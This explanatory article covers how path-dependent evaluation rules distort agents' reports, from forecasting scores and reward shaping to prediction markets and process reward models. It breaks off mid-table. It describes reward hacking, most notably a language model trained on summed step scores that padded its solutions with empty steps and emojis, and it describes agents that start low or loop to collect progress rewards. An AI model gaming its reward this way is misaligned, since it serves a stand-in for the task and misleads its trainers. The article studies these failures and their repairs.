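# Path-Dependent Evaluation Criteria and the Strategic Distortions They Induce in Learned Agents

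## What it means to judge an agent by its path

Many evaluations depend on more than the final answer. A weather service may want tomorrow's hurricane forecast to stay close to today's, and a developer may train a language model by rewarding it for improving on its own first draft. Both use a path-dependent evaluation criterion, a rule for judging an agent by how its successive reports or actions relate to one another. An agent here is any person, organisation or computer program that acts in several steps. Some of these rules reward an agent most for reporting something it does not believe, or for doing less than it could. Economists have studied such incentives in human forecasters for decades, and the same incentives now affect machine-learning systems, because training shapes their behaviour by rewarding some outputs over others.

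### One bill, two forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a bill will pass, once on Monday and again on Friday. On Monday its belief is 0.5. A committee meets on Thursday, and the committee's decision will move the forecaster's belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The final vote comes a week later.

An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and then 0.9 or 0.1. Compare it with two others who hold exactly the same beliefs. A "steady" forecaster repeats 0.5 on Friday, whatever the committee did. A "low-start" forecaster reports 0 on Monday, which it does not believe, and gives its honest figure on Friday. To measure accuracy, take the quadratic score S = 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. A perfect report earns 1. On average the three do as follows:

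| Forecaster | Reports | Friday's score | Size of change | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Steady | 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-start | 0, then 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

A rule that scores only final accuracy ranks the honest and low-start forecasters equally, because it ignores Monday's forecasts. A rule that favours small changes ranks the steady forecaster first, even though that forecaster discarded everything it learned on Thursday. A rule that rewards improvement ranks the low-start forecaster far ahead, entirely because its Monday forecast was bad.

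Some notation makes the difference exact. Write r₁, …, r_T for the path, meaning the ordered series of reports that the agent makes before the outcome y is known. An endpoint criterion is a function of the last report and the outcome alone. There is also a rule that uses every report and still does not compare them:

w₁S(r₁, y) + w₂S(r₂, y) + … + w_T S(r_T, y), with positive weights that the evaluator fixes in advance.

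Some criteria score each report independently and add up the scores. Under such a criterion, Monday's report has no effect on the score Friday's report can get, so if honesty is the best policy for one report, it is the best policy for all of them. A criterion is path-dependent when it uses the earlier reports and has no equivalent form as a sum of independent scores.

The stability rule and the improvement rule fail that test for different reasons. A stability penalty of (r₂ − r₁)² expands to include the product of the two reports, so the forecaster's best report on Friday depends on Monday's report. The improvement rule, S(r₂, y) − S(r₁, y), contains no such product, but it gives Monday's accuracy a negative weight. Over many steps the middle terms cancel (a telescoping sum), leaving the negative weight only on the accuracy of the starting value. This does harm when the agent produces the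 starting value itself, but not when the agent cannot influence it.

### Why the quadratic score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) uses the quadratic score in exactly the form above and credits it to Brier, whose name it often carries. The proof takes two lines. If the forecaster believes p and reports r, then

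E[S] = 1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²
  = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term contains r, and it is zero when r = p. Any other report does strictly worse, so the score is *strictly* proper. The expected penalty for a false report is its squared distance from the belief. *LLM eBay* (2026), a design for a marketplace in language models, proves this for reports with several components.

Because the penalty grows with the squared distance between the report and the belief, small lies lower the expected score very little. With a belief of 0.5, a report of 0 lowers it by 0.25, but a report of 0.55 lowers it by only 0.0025. So even a weak second incentive will usually move the report a little.

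*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent who earns a proper score for a report and also gains something if the report wins approval for an action. Suppose the evaluator wants to approve any action with at least a 0.5 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.04 of score to the agent. An evaluator who knows this can set the bar for approval at 0.7. An agent that believes the chance is 0.5 loses exactly 0.04 of score by claiming 0.7, so agents with beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7 will claim 0.7, while agents with beliefs below 0.5 won't because they would lose more than 0.04. The evaluator then approves exactly the right agents, though many of the reports are false, so a distortion that the evaluator can predict need not ruin the decision. A path-dependent term affects a report in much the same way, by adding a second reward on top of accuracy, but that reward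 also depends on the agent's own earlier report.

The weights on a sum of scores also have to be independent of the outcome. The passage of a bill, for example, becomes known at once, while its failure may become certain only when the session ends. A forecaster who cares less about later scores will then weight the two outcomes differently, so the delay distorts the report even though the written rule is proper. If a score after passage counts fully and a score after failure counts 0.8, the best report for a belief of 0.5 is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.56. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) derives this kind of upward bias for forecasters who favour immediate rewards.

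### How training enters

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by trial and error. The system has a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. After an action it receives a number, the *reward*. The rewards from one step to the end of the task add up to the *return*, in which later rewards usually count for less:

G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

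In textbooks such as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later adds about 0.35 to the return of the present action. Training makes actions more likely when a high return follows them, and deciding which earlier actions deserve the credit is called the *credit assignment* problem.

If the evaluator rewards the low-start forecaster on Friday for improving, Monday's report receives γ times that reward as credit. If γ is 0, Monday's report receives no credit, and training never connects the bad report on Monday with the good one on Friday. The criterion favours a low start in either case, but whether a trained agent learns to start low depends on how training distributes the credit.

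In the standard theory, a reward depends only on the current state and action. Rewards that depend on the whole history are called "non-Markovian", and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) traces their study to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove. "Non-Markovian" is the nearest technical term to "path-dependent", but it also covers harmless cases. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), for example, an agent in a simulated office must finish several subtasks in a set order. The order is part of the task, so rewarding the agent for following it causes no distortion.

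A trained system can distort its reports without planning to, even though the word "strategic" may suggest a plan. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become something the system wants. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, this reinforces the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up, and the robot need not think about the button. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, describe training as selection among patterns of computation. They use "motivation" to model a system's behaviour, without claiming that a matching mechanism exists inside it.

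In the bill example, the policy happens to report a low number on Monday in some training runs. Those runs earn more reward, so low Monday reports become more frequent. Strategic distortion here means a departure from the agent's best estimate or best effort that raises its expected evaluation, whatever produced it. It is closely related to reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as maximising a stand-in for the real objective while serving the objective itself worse.

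*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris, points out that agents that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently in use, depending on what drives them. For example, once the payments for improvement stop, a forecaster that starts low out of habit would presumably keep doing so, while one that starts low to improve its score would stop.

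### Distortion and its lookalikes

A forecaster who says 0.9 on Friday will see the bill fail one time in ten and then score only 0.19, through honest error. *AlphaBet* (2026), a method for training language models to forecast, distinguishes an *information gap* from a *reporting gap*. The information gap is the difference between the probability the available documents would support and the probability supported by the material the model gathered. The reporting gap is the difference between that second probability and the one the model states. Distortion can affect only the reporting gap, but bad reasoning can affect it too.

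Cognitive bias is much harder to rule out. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, studied a quarterly American survey of around 40 professional forecasters. For every variable and horizon, the forecasts stayed too close to the forecaster's own earlier expectations. A forecaster who deliberately held back revisions to look consistent would produce the same pattern, but the paper's model reproduces it without that incentive. The model's forecasters underestimate the noise in their private information by a factor of two to five, so they put too much trust in their old forecasts, which rest on that information. Adam and colleagues do not rule out other explanations, including strategic ones.

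The pattern of behaviour alone will rarely show whether an incentive distorted it. A better test keeps the task and removes the incentive. Gemmi and Valchev (2026), in *Biased surveys*, found that professional forecasters overreact to their own information and underreact to common information, as they would if they exaggerated to stand out. They found no such bias in forecast data free of strategic incentives. This is fairly strong evidence of distortion in their setting, though it does not carry over to every survey or every bias. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested models in which forecasters imitate the prediction patterns of able colleagues. They rejected these models based on the data and judged their evidence more consistent with behavioural explanations.

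Selection can produce another false alarm. Suppose a hundred forecasters each toss a coin on Monday and report 0 or 1 accordingly. Their expected score is 0.5, below the 0.75 that an honest 0.5 earns. But about fifty of them will score a perfect 1, and an evaluator who promotes the best record on that one bill will promote a coin-tosser. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues more generally, using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts, that a correct call on an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement, because people who weigh all the evidence seldom make such calls.

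The coin-tossers are not distorting strategically, because their reports lower their expected evaluation. The evaluator looked only at the ones who got lucky. But repeated selection can produce real distortion. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated laboratories under pressure to publish, and the quality of research fell. If careless methods yield more papers, and successful laboratories pass their methods on, standards decline without anyone deciding to lower them. The laboratories differ from the coin-tossers because careless methods raise their expected payoff. Training a neural network on a flawed reward looks more like the laboratory case.

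### Why evaluators look at paths at all

An evaluator could avoid much of this by waiting for the outcome and scoring each report on its own, but often it cannot wait. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. The checks compare answers to logically related questions, so a model that gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election fails immediately. In tests on questions with known answers, more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some checks. However, adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent did not improve its accuracy, so consistency was informative only when it was not being optimised.

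In other settings the outcome does become known, but it reveals too little about which steps were right. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that the model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a typical hard competition problem. A single "correct" or "incorrect" at the end is the only feedback on all of them. In one software-engineering setup, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a run fails because of one wrong action at the third turn, simple training methods penalise dozens of good later actions just as heavily. This gives developers a reason to want scores along the way. Employers have another reason, because a series of reports may reveal who is good at the job. Economists study this with models of reputation.

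In all these cases the evaluator uses the path to learn about something else. But people sometimes care about the path itself, because they act on early reports. A family that boards up its windows on Monday and takes the boards down on Tuesday loses time and effort to the reversal, even if the last forecast turns out to be accurate. Training slides from the US National Hurricane Center (2012) say that the previous official forecast strongly constrains the next one, and that a large change followed by a retreat can damage credibility. Forecasters normally make changes in small steps. *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters* (Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues, 2024), written by Center staff, still describes continuity as a requirement alongside accuracy.

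How much users value such continuity is less certain. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, noted that forecasters sometimes hesitate to revise a forecast even when they have newer and possibly better information, because they believe inconsistency reduces users' trust. When Burgeno and Joslyn began their experiments, there was little evidence for that belief, whereas it was well documented that inaccurate forecasts reduce trust.

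## When payment for progress changes nothing

The low-start forecaster in the bill example gained from the improvement rule because it chose its own baseline. When an agent cannot choose its baseline, rewarding progress can be harmless, and reinforcement learning has an exact result on when this happens.

The result concerns *reward shaping*, which Laud (2004) explains through animal training in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A trainer who wants an animal to press a lever can wait for it to do so by accident, but feeding it whenever it approaches the lever works faster. Similarly, a software agent rewarded only at a distant goal may wander for a very long time before it receives anything, so programmers add small rewards for getting closer. The agent may then learn to collect the small rewards and never pursue the goal.

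*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper that solved this problem, gives a simple example. An agent moves along a row of positions that leads to a goal. It loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the programmer adds 3 points for every step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back again. With no time limit and no discounting, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting a further 3 points for every step back fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did before the programmer added anything.

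### The theorem

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed that this cure works in general. It models a task as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent is in a state s, such as a position on the row, and takes an action a. It then moves to a state s′, with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). As before, γ is the discount factor.

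The programmer now chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number. More promising states would normally get higher numbers, but the theorem allows any function at all. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

According to the theorem, a policy that is best under R + F is also best under R alone, and the reverse holds too.

To see why, follow the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ and add up the extra rewards, discounting each one as training would:

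[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The agent receives the potential of each middle state on arriving and pays it back on leaving, so the middle terms cancel. After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within some limit. In a task that does end, the programmer sets the potential of the end state to zero. Either way,

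return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀).

The agent was in s₀ before it did anything, so its actions cannot change Φ(s₀). Every policy therefore loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change. This also holds when outcomes are random, because the terms cancel on every path and therefore on average. Klassen gives a longer proof using the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states after it, and notes that near-optimal policies also remain near-optimal.

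Height on a hillside works the same way. A walker's total climb minus total descent depends only on where the walk started and ended.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the programmer knows more about the task, any change to the reward other than rescaling it or adding a difference of potentials may make a worse policy look best. Such a change can still be harmless in a particular case. In Klassen's example, a reward of 3 for each step forward would do no harm if the agent could not step back.

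### How the cancellation fails

The proof assumes that the agent did not choose the starting state. Suppose an agent writes a draft and then revises it, the potential Φ measures the quality of the text, and there is no discounting. The final version will have a quality of 0.9 whichever draft the agent writes. If the evaluator rewards only the improvement made in revision, a careful draft of quality 0.6 earns 0.3 and a careless one of quality 0.2 earns 0.7. The evaluator started the sum too late, because writing the draft was already an action. If the blank page has potential 0 and the evaluator also rewards writing the draft, both agents earn 0.9 in total, the careful one as 0.6 + 0.3 and the careless one as 0.2 + 0.7.

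The discount in the shaping formula must also match the discount in training. Suppose training uses γ = 0.9, but the programmer sets the shaping reward to the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). An agent that moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 receives 1. It loses 1 when it moves back, but that loss comes a step later and counts for only 0.9, so the agent gains 0.1 from the round trip. Repeating the trip forever is worth about 0.53, so the agent would do better to keep going than to stop at its starting position for a real reward of 0.5. Under the correct formula, the agent receives 0.9 for going up, and the later loss of 1 also counts for 0.9, so the trip earns nothing.

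The opposite mismatch makes agents avoid promising states. If the formula uses a discount factor of 0.9 but training does not discount, every step spent waiting in a state with potential 1 reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. For language models, the right formula is usually the plain difference in potential. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers commonly set γ to 1 because responses have a finite length.

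Shaping rewards can also change which outcome the agent prefers if it keeps them when an episode (one complete attempt at a task) ends. Suppose an undiscounted agent starts at potential 0 and can finish in either of two places. The first has potential 5 and a real reward of 1, and the second has potential 0 and a real reward of 3. If the agent keeps its shaping rewards, it gets 6 in the first place and 3 in the second, so it picks the wrong one. Subtracting the remaining potential at the end of the episode brings the totals back to 1 and 3. A time limit can cause this error, because an agent that runs out of time beside the goal keeps all the shaping rewards it got for approaching.

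Klassen's example gives the four positions on the row potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and gives the goal a potential of 9 rather than zero. This does no harm there because the example has no discounting, so every path that reaches the goal ends with the same 9. With discounting, an earlier 9 would be worth more than a later one, and the agent would have an extra incentive to reach the goal quickly.

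An evaluator may prefer to leave the final potential in the payment, for example when Φ is the accuracy of a forecast and the final accuracy is what the evaluator wants to buy. But the agent would profit from any error in the last measurement, though errors in the middle of the path would still cancel.

Finally, losses have to count as much as gains. Suppose Φ takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1 along a path, with no discounting. The changes are +1, −1 and +1, which add up to the net gain of 1. An evaluator that rewards only the gains gives 2. Each further trip down and up adds another 1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the trip. Penalizing losses at half the rate only slows this down, since each extra trip still earns 0.5.

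### The bicycle that went in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish article on the balancing part of the work, describes an agent that learned to balance with punishment for falling over as its only feedback. At each step, the agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of the handlebars and how fast these were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

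Riding to a goal was harder, and for this task Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for progress. In their first experiments, according to a passage Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. They noted that their reward function did reward this behaviour.

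On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and about 40 metres further away during the other half. If the reward grew with the distance gained, each lap added a reward for 40 metres of progress even though the bicycle ended where it started. If the programmers had used the negative of the distance to the goal as a potential, the shaping rewards over a full lap would have summed to zero or nearly zero. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" of this kind to rewards that are not potential-based, and give methods for building potentials from distances and from subgoals.

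Randløv and Alstrøm did get their agent to the goal. According to Laud, they tuned the shaping reward by hand until it struck a suitable trade-off between balance and direction. Hand-tuning can work, but it has to be redone for each new task, and Laud says that the need for it prompted his research on shaping rewards that adjust to experience.

The circling bicycle is a good illustration but rather weak evidence. The reward clearly encouraged circling, but a steady turn may also be an easy way to keep a bicycle upright, so the reward may not have been the only cause. Laud's thesis has a more controlled comparison, in which a simulated two-legged walker learned to walk as fast as it could and only the reward was changed. Without shaping, the walker eventually covered about 12 metres. Laud then added a shaping reward that depended on a preset step size and was not a difference of potentials.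 The walker reached 12.5 metres with the setting for large steps, but it learned to cover only about 3 with the setting for small steps, less than the unshaped walker managed almost at once.

### Unchanged incentives, changed learning

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how quickly an agent finds that policy, or whether it finds it at all in the time available. The ideal potential Φ of a state is the best return the agent can achieve from there. Klassen notes that with this potential, the best achievable return after shaping is zero from every state, which makes learning easy. A programmer who already knew those values would have little need to train the agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate.

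Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where the agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated that each attempted step towards the goal makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they set Φ to minus the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Shaping sped up learning in their experiments. Laud objects that they did little to analyse which potentials speed learning up and which slow it down.

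Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* helps explain the difference. Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, and these estimates need starting values. Wiewiora proved that an agent whose starting values come from Φ makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. The shaping therefore amounts to a first guess about which states are good, which saves time if the guess is good but takes experience to correct if it is bad.

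Training may stop or settle on a poor policy before that happens. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a method for keeping agents safe while they learn, tested two shaping schemes based on potentials. In a small grid world, one made learning less stable and led to a suboptimal policy, while the other improved stability and led to the best policy. With a different learning algorithm, the first scheme did even worse, and the agent fell back on the safest available behaviour and earned no reward. This failure isn't strategic distortion, because the agent missed reward it could have earned.

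### A market that pays for improvement

The same cancellation lies behind a kind of prediction market devised by the economist Robin Hanson. In a *market scoring rule*, there is one public forecast for an event, which starts at some value r₀. Traders arrive in turn, and each may replace the current forecast with a new one. After the event, a trader who changed the forecast from r to r′ receives

S(r′, y) − S(r, y),

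where S is a proper scoring rule and y is the outcome. A trader who made the forecast worse has to pay. Added up over all the traders, the payments telescope to the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. With the quadratic score and an opening forecast of 0.5, the organiser can never lose more than 0.25, however many people trade.

A trader who comes only once cannot affect the amount S(r, y) that the organiser subtracts, because the forecast r was set before she arrived. Her best report under S is therefore her true belief p. Under the quadratic score, her expected profit is then (r − p)², the squared distance between the forecast she replaced and her belief.

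Now suppose Alice trades, Bob trades after her, and then Alice trades again. If her two forecasts are a₁ and a₂ and Bob's is b, her total is

S(a₁, y) − S(r₀, y) + S(a₂, y) − S(b, y).

If Bob had not traded, Alice's second trade would have started from a₁, and her first forecast would have cancelled out of her total. But Bob did trade, and Alice does not have to pay for the change he made, so the score of his forecast b is subtracted in her total. She therefore gains if he does badly, and she can influence him because he learns from her first report.

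Suppose a bill will pass only if two committees both approve it, and each independently approves it with probability 0.5. The market opens at 0.25. Alice has learned that the first committee rejected the bill, so she knows it will fail. Bob knows only what the second committee decided. If Alice honestly reports 0, she earns 0.0625 and leaves nothing to correct later. If she reports 0.5, as if the first committee had approved the bill, she loses 0.1875 at first. If the second committee approved it, Bob then thinks the bill is certain to pass and reports 1, and Alice earns 1 point by changing the forecast to 0. If the second committee rejected it, Bob reports 0 and Alice earns nothing more. On average she makes 0.5 − 0.1875 = 0.3125, five times what she would earn by reporting honestly.

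Bluffing doesn't pay in every market. Suppose that Alice and Bob have each seen a separate poll, that each poll points to the right result 80% of the time, and that the errors of the two polls are independent. The market opens at 0.5, and Alice's poll puts the chance at 0.8. She could report that, or wait for Bob to trade first, or falsely report 0.2. Her expected profits in the two markets are as follows, if Bob takes any report from her at face value and reads nothing into her silence:

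| What Alice and Bob know | Honest first report | No first report | False first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One committee's decision each | 0.063 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| One poll each | 0.090 | 0.042 | −0.075 |

In the committee example, Bob's information means little until he combines it with Alice's, so a false report from her can mislead him completely. In the poll example, both polls are evidence about the same thing. Bob's own poll partly protects him from a false report, and if Alice waits, he will take much of the profit she could have made.

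A sensible Bob would not trust Alice if he knew that she was coming back. Even so, the committee example shows that traders in such a market cannot all stay honest, because once Bob trusts Alice, she does better by lying. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) analyse what happens when all the traders reason about one another in this way, and which kinds of information lead to truthful trading. Chen and colleagues call market scoring rules "myopically incentive compatible", meaning that telling the truth is the best policy for traders who ignore how a report affects their profit from later trades. A trading program trained with γ = 0 would be such a trader.

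### Adding up the path

We can analyze all of these cases, and any other progress reward, with the same calculation. We add up the rewards the agent receives at each step, discounted as in training, and cancel the terms that offset each other. For each remaining term, we then ask whether the agent can change it and whether the evaluator would want it to.

Suppose a company pays its maintenance team for reducing the number of open faults. If it pays for every fall in the number and ignores the rises, the team can earn more by causing faults and then fixing them. If it also deducts money for rises at the same rate, the total payment depends only on the first count minus the last. The team then has a reason to finish with a low count, which is what the company wants, provided that the team cannot get one by leaving faults unrecorded. The first count is safe if somebody else made it before the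 team knew about the scheme, but if the team made it, the team had a reason to inflate it.

When a language model earns a positive score for each step of its reasoning, the scores do not cancel, so the total grows with the number of steps. The model controls how many steps it writes, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that a model trained this way learned to pad its solutions.

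## Scoring each step of a model's reasoning

During training, Gao and colleagues used a *process reward model* to score the steps written by the model that learned to pad its solutions. This program, usually itself a language model, reads a problem and the solution so far and scores the latest step, often by estimating the probability that it is correct. The alternative is an *outcome reward*, an endpoint criterion that depends only on whether the final answer is right.

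### From checking solutions to training on the checks

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. They worried that a model rewarded only for its final answers could get them right through faulty reasoning, which would not help a student trying to follow the solution. Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and a process reward model learned from these marks.

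That reward model then guided reinforcement learning. The language model wrote 96 candidates for each step, the highest-scoring candidate became part of the solution, and the language model later learned to imitate the finished solutions. The scores of later steps did not count toward earlier ones, so this method did not reward longer solutions. It got 12.9% of final answers wrong, against 12.7% for a similar method whose reward model had learned only from final answers.

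At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger study, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using harder competition-style problems from a collection called MATH. Their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A language model then wrote many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the solution that the process reward model scored highest was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the same approach reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers.

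Lightman and colleagues did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. They called that a natural next step, but it turned out to be difficult. When a process reward model only selects among solutions, its mistakes matter only if one of those solutions happens to benefit from them. Training on its scores makes the solution-writing model produce more of whatever the process reward model overrates. There was a hint of this problem in the first phase of labelling, when annotators built up solutions step by step and often got stuck in long runs of steps that "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress".

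### Four ways to combine the scores

Suppose one solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and another has twelve steps, most of them padding, that each score 0.8. An evaluator could add up the scores, average them, take the lowest, or credit each step with the change from the previous score, starting from 0.

| Rule | Four steps at 0.9 | Twelve steps at 0.8 | How a model can exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
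| Sum | 3.6 | 9.6 | Write more steps |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.8 | Surround a weak step with easy ones |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.8 | Write little and attempt nothing difficult |
| Sum of changes | 0.9 | 0.8 | Make the last step look good |

Only the sum is higher for the padded solution. Discounting later scores narrows the gap but doesn't close it. At γ = 0.9, the short solution totals 3.1 and the padded one 5.7. A separate reward for the right answer doesn't necessarily help either. Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5 and each step score a weight of 1. With those weights, the short solution earns 8.6 if its answer is right, and the padded one earns 9.6 even if its answer is wrong.

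Scoring a solution by the mean of its step scores has a subtler flaw, because a model can raise the mean by adding easy steps. A solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 averages 0.8, and adding eight trivial steps at 0.95 would raise the average to 0.9 without fixing the weak step. If the solution were scored by its minimum instead, the extra steps would leave the score at 0.5. But the model could then raise the score to 0.9 by leaving out the weak step, even if that was the only step that tackled the hard part of the problem.

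If each step is scored by how much it changes the running score, the changes add up to the last score minus the starting value. When the starting value is fixed, and not taken from the model's own first step, the total depends only on the last score, so the model gains nothing by padding its reasoning with extra steps.

Lightman and colleagues used a fifth rule, multiplying the step probabilities together to estimate the chance that every step is correct. This gives the short solution 0.66 and the padded one 0.07. However, a solution that needs twelve steps and scores 0.9 on each gets only 0.28, so the product also penalises solutions that are long because they need to be. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of each probability as the step's reward, and adding these rewards ranks solutions exactly as the product does. Since the logarithm of a probability is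 never above zero, an extra step can't raise the total, but a model can avoid further negative rewards by stopping early.

### Padding, and two repairs

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematical questions with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained their process reward model on automatic labels. A larger model tried to finish each partial solution eight times, and the latest step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. This method tends to accept padding, because an empty step does little to stop the larger model from solving the problem.

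Adding the raw step scores to the reward for right answers made solutions much longer. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98 and 0.96 but contained no mathematics. It then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each but still added to the total, which reached 146.42. Since no step can score more than 1, the solution must have had well over a hundred steps.

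The first repair, which Gao and colleagues call Clip, subtracts a threshold η from every score and sets anything above zero to zero:

reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0).

With η = 0.9, the four-step solution earns 0 and the twelve-step one earns −1.2. Good steps leave the total unchanged and poor ones lower it, so padding can't raise the score. The model does have an incentive to write fewer steps when some are likely to score badly.

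The second repair, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with K steps, step k earns r_k − r_{k+1}. The next-to-last step keeps its whole score r_{K−1}, and the last step earns only the reward for a right answer, which we can call C. Added up, the step rewards telescope:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁.

If step scores have weight α, the whole solution therefore earns αr₁ + C. Only the first step's score remains in this total, but the model still has reason to score well on later steps, because training credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards. For any step k before the last, these add up to αr_k + C. Suppose α is 1 and the steps before the final answer score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Their rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.8, but their credits are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, each plus C. The second step's score of 0.6 is subtracted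 from the first step's reward, so it doesn't reduce the second step's credit.

Under Delta, each step's credit thus depends only on its own score and the final answer, much as if the discount factor for step scores were zero. A model that is ready to answer can still gain by delaying, because it gets credit C for answering at once but αr + C for first writing a harmless step that scores r. At Gao and colleagues' weights, a harmless step scoring 0.9 adds as much credit as an 18-point rise in the chance of a right answer. They nevertheless report that Delta made training stable, so this incentive to delay was apparently too weak to do visible harm in their runs.

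Their tests on MATH gave these results:

| Reward during training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 |
| Right answer only | 30.58 |
| Right answer and raw step scores | 11.16 |
| Right answer and Clip | 30.30 |
| Right answer and Delta | 30.68 |
| Right answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The figure for raw step scores was measured after the first of five passes through the training data, and performance fell further after that. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, and performance fell from 29.66% after two passes to 12.36% after five.

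Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by adding nonsense steps, repeating a middle step or repeating the last sentence. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step could still leave the padded versions with a higher total than the original. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed when the last sentence appeared enough times. Clip and Delta kept the totals within bounds.

The two repairs prevented the damage, but they added little to a plain reward for right answers. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both repaired scores to that reward changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points when the models always chose the most likely next word. When the models instead sampled each word according to its probability, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

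### Judging a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the summing itself. They trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' labels and changed how training distributes the credit. Each step up to and including the worst one gets credit equal to the worst step's score, and later steps get none. Suppose four steps score 0.8, 0.9, −0.5 and 0.7, where the third is a mistake:

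| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
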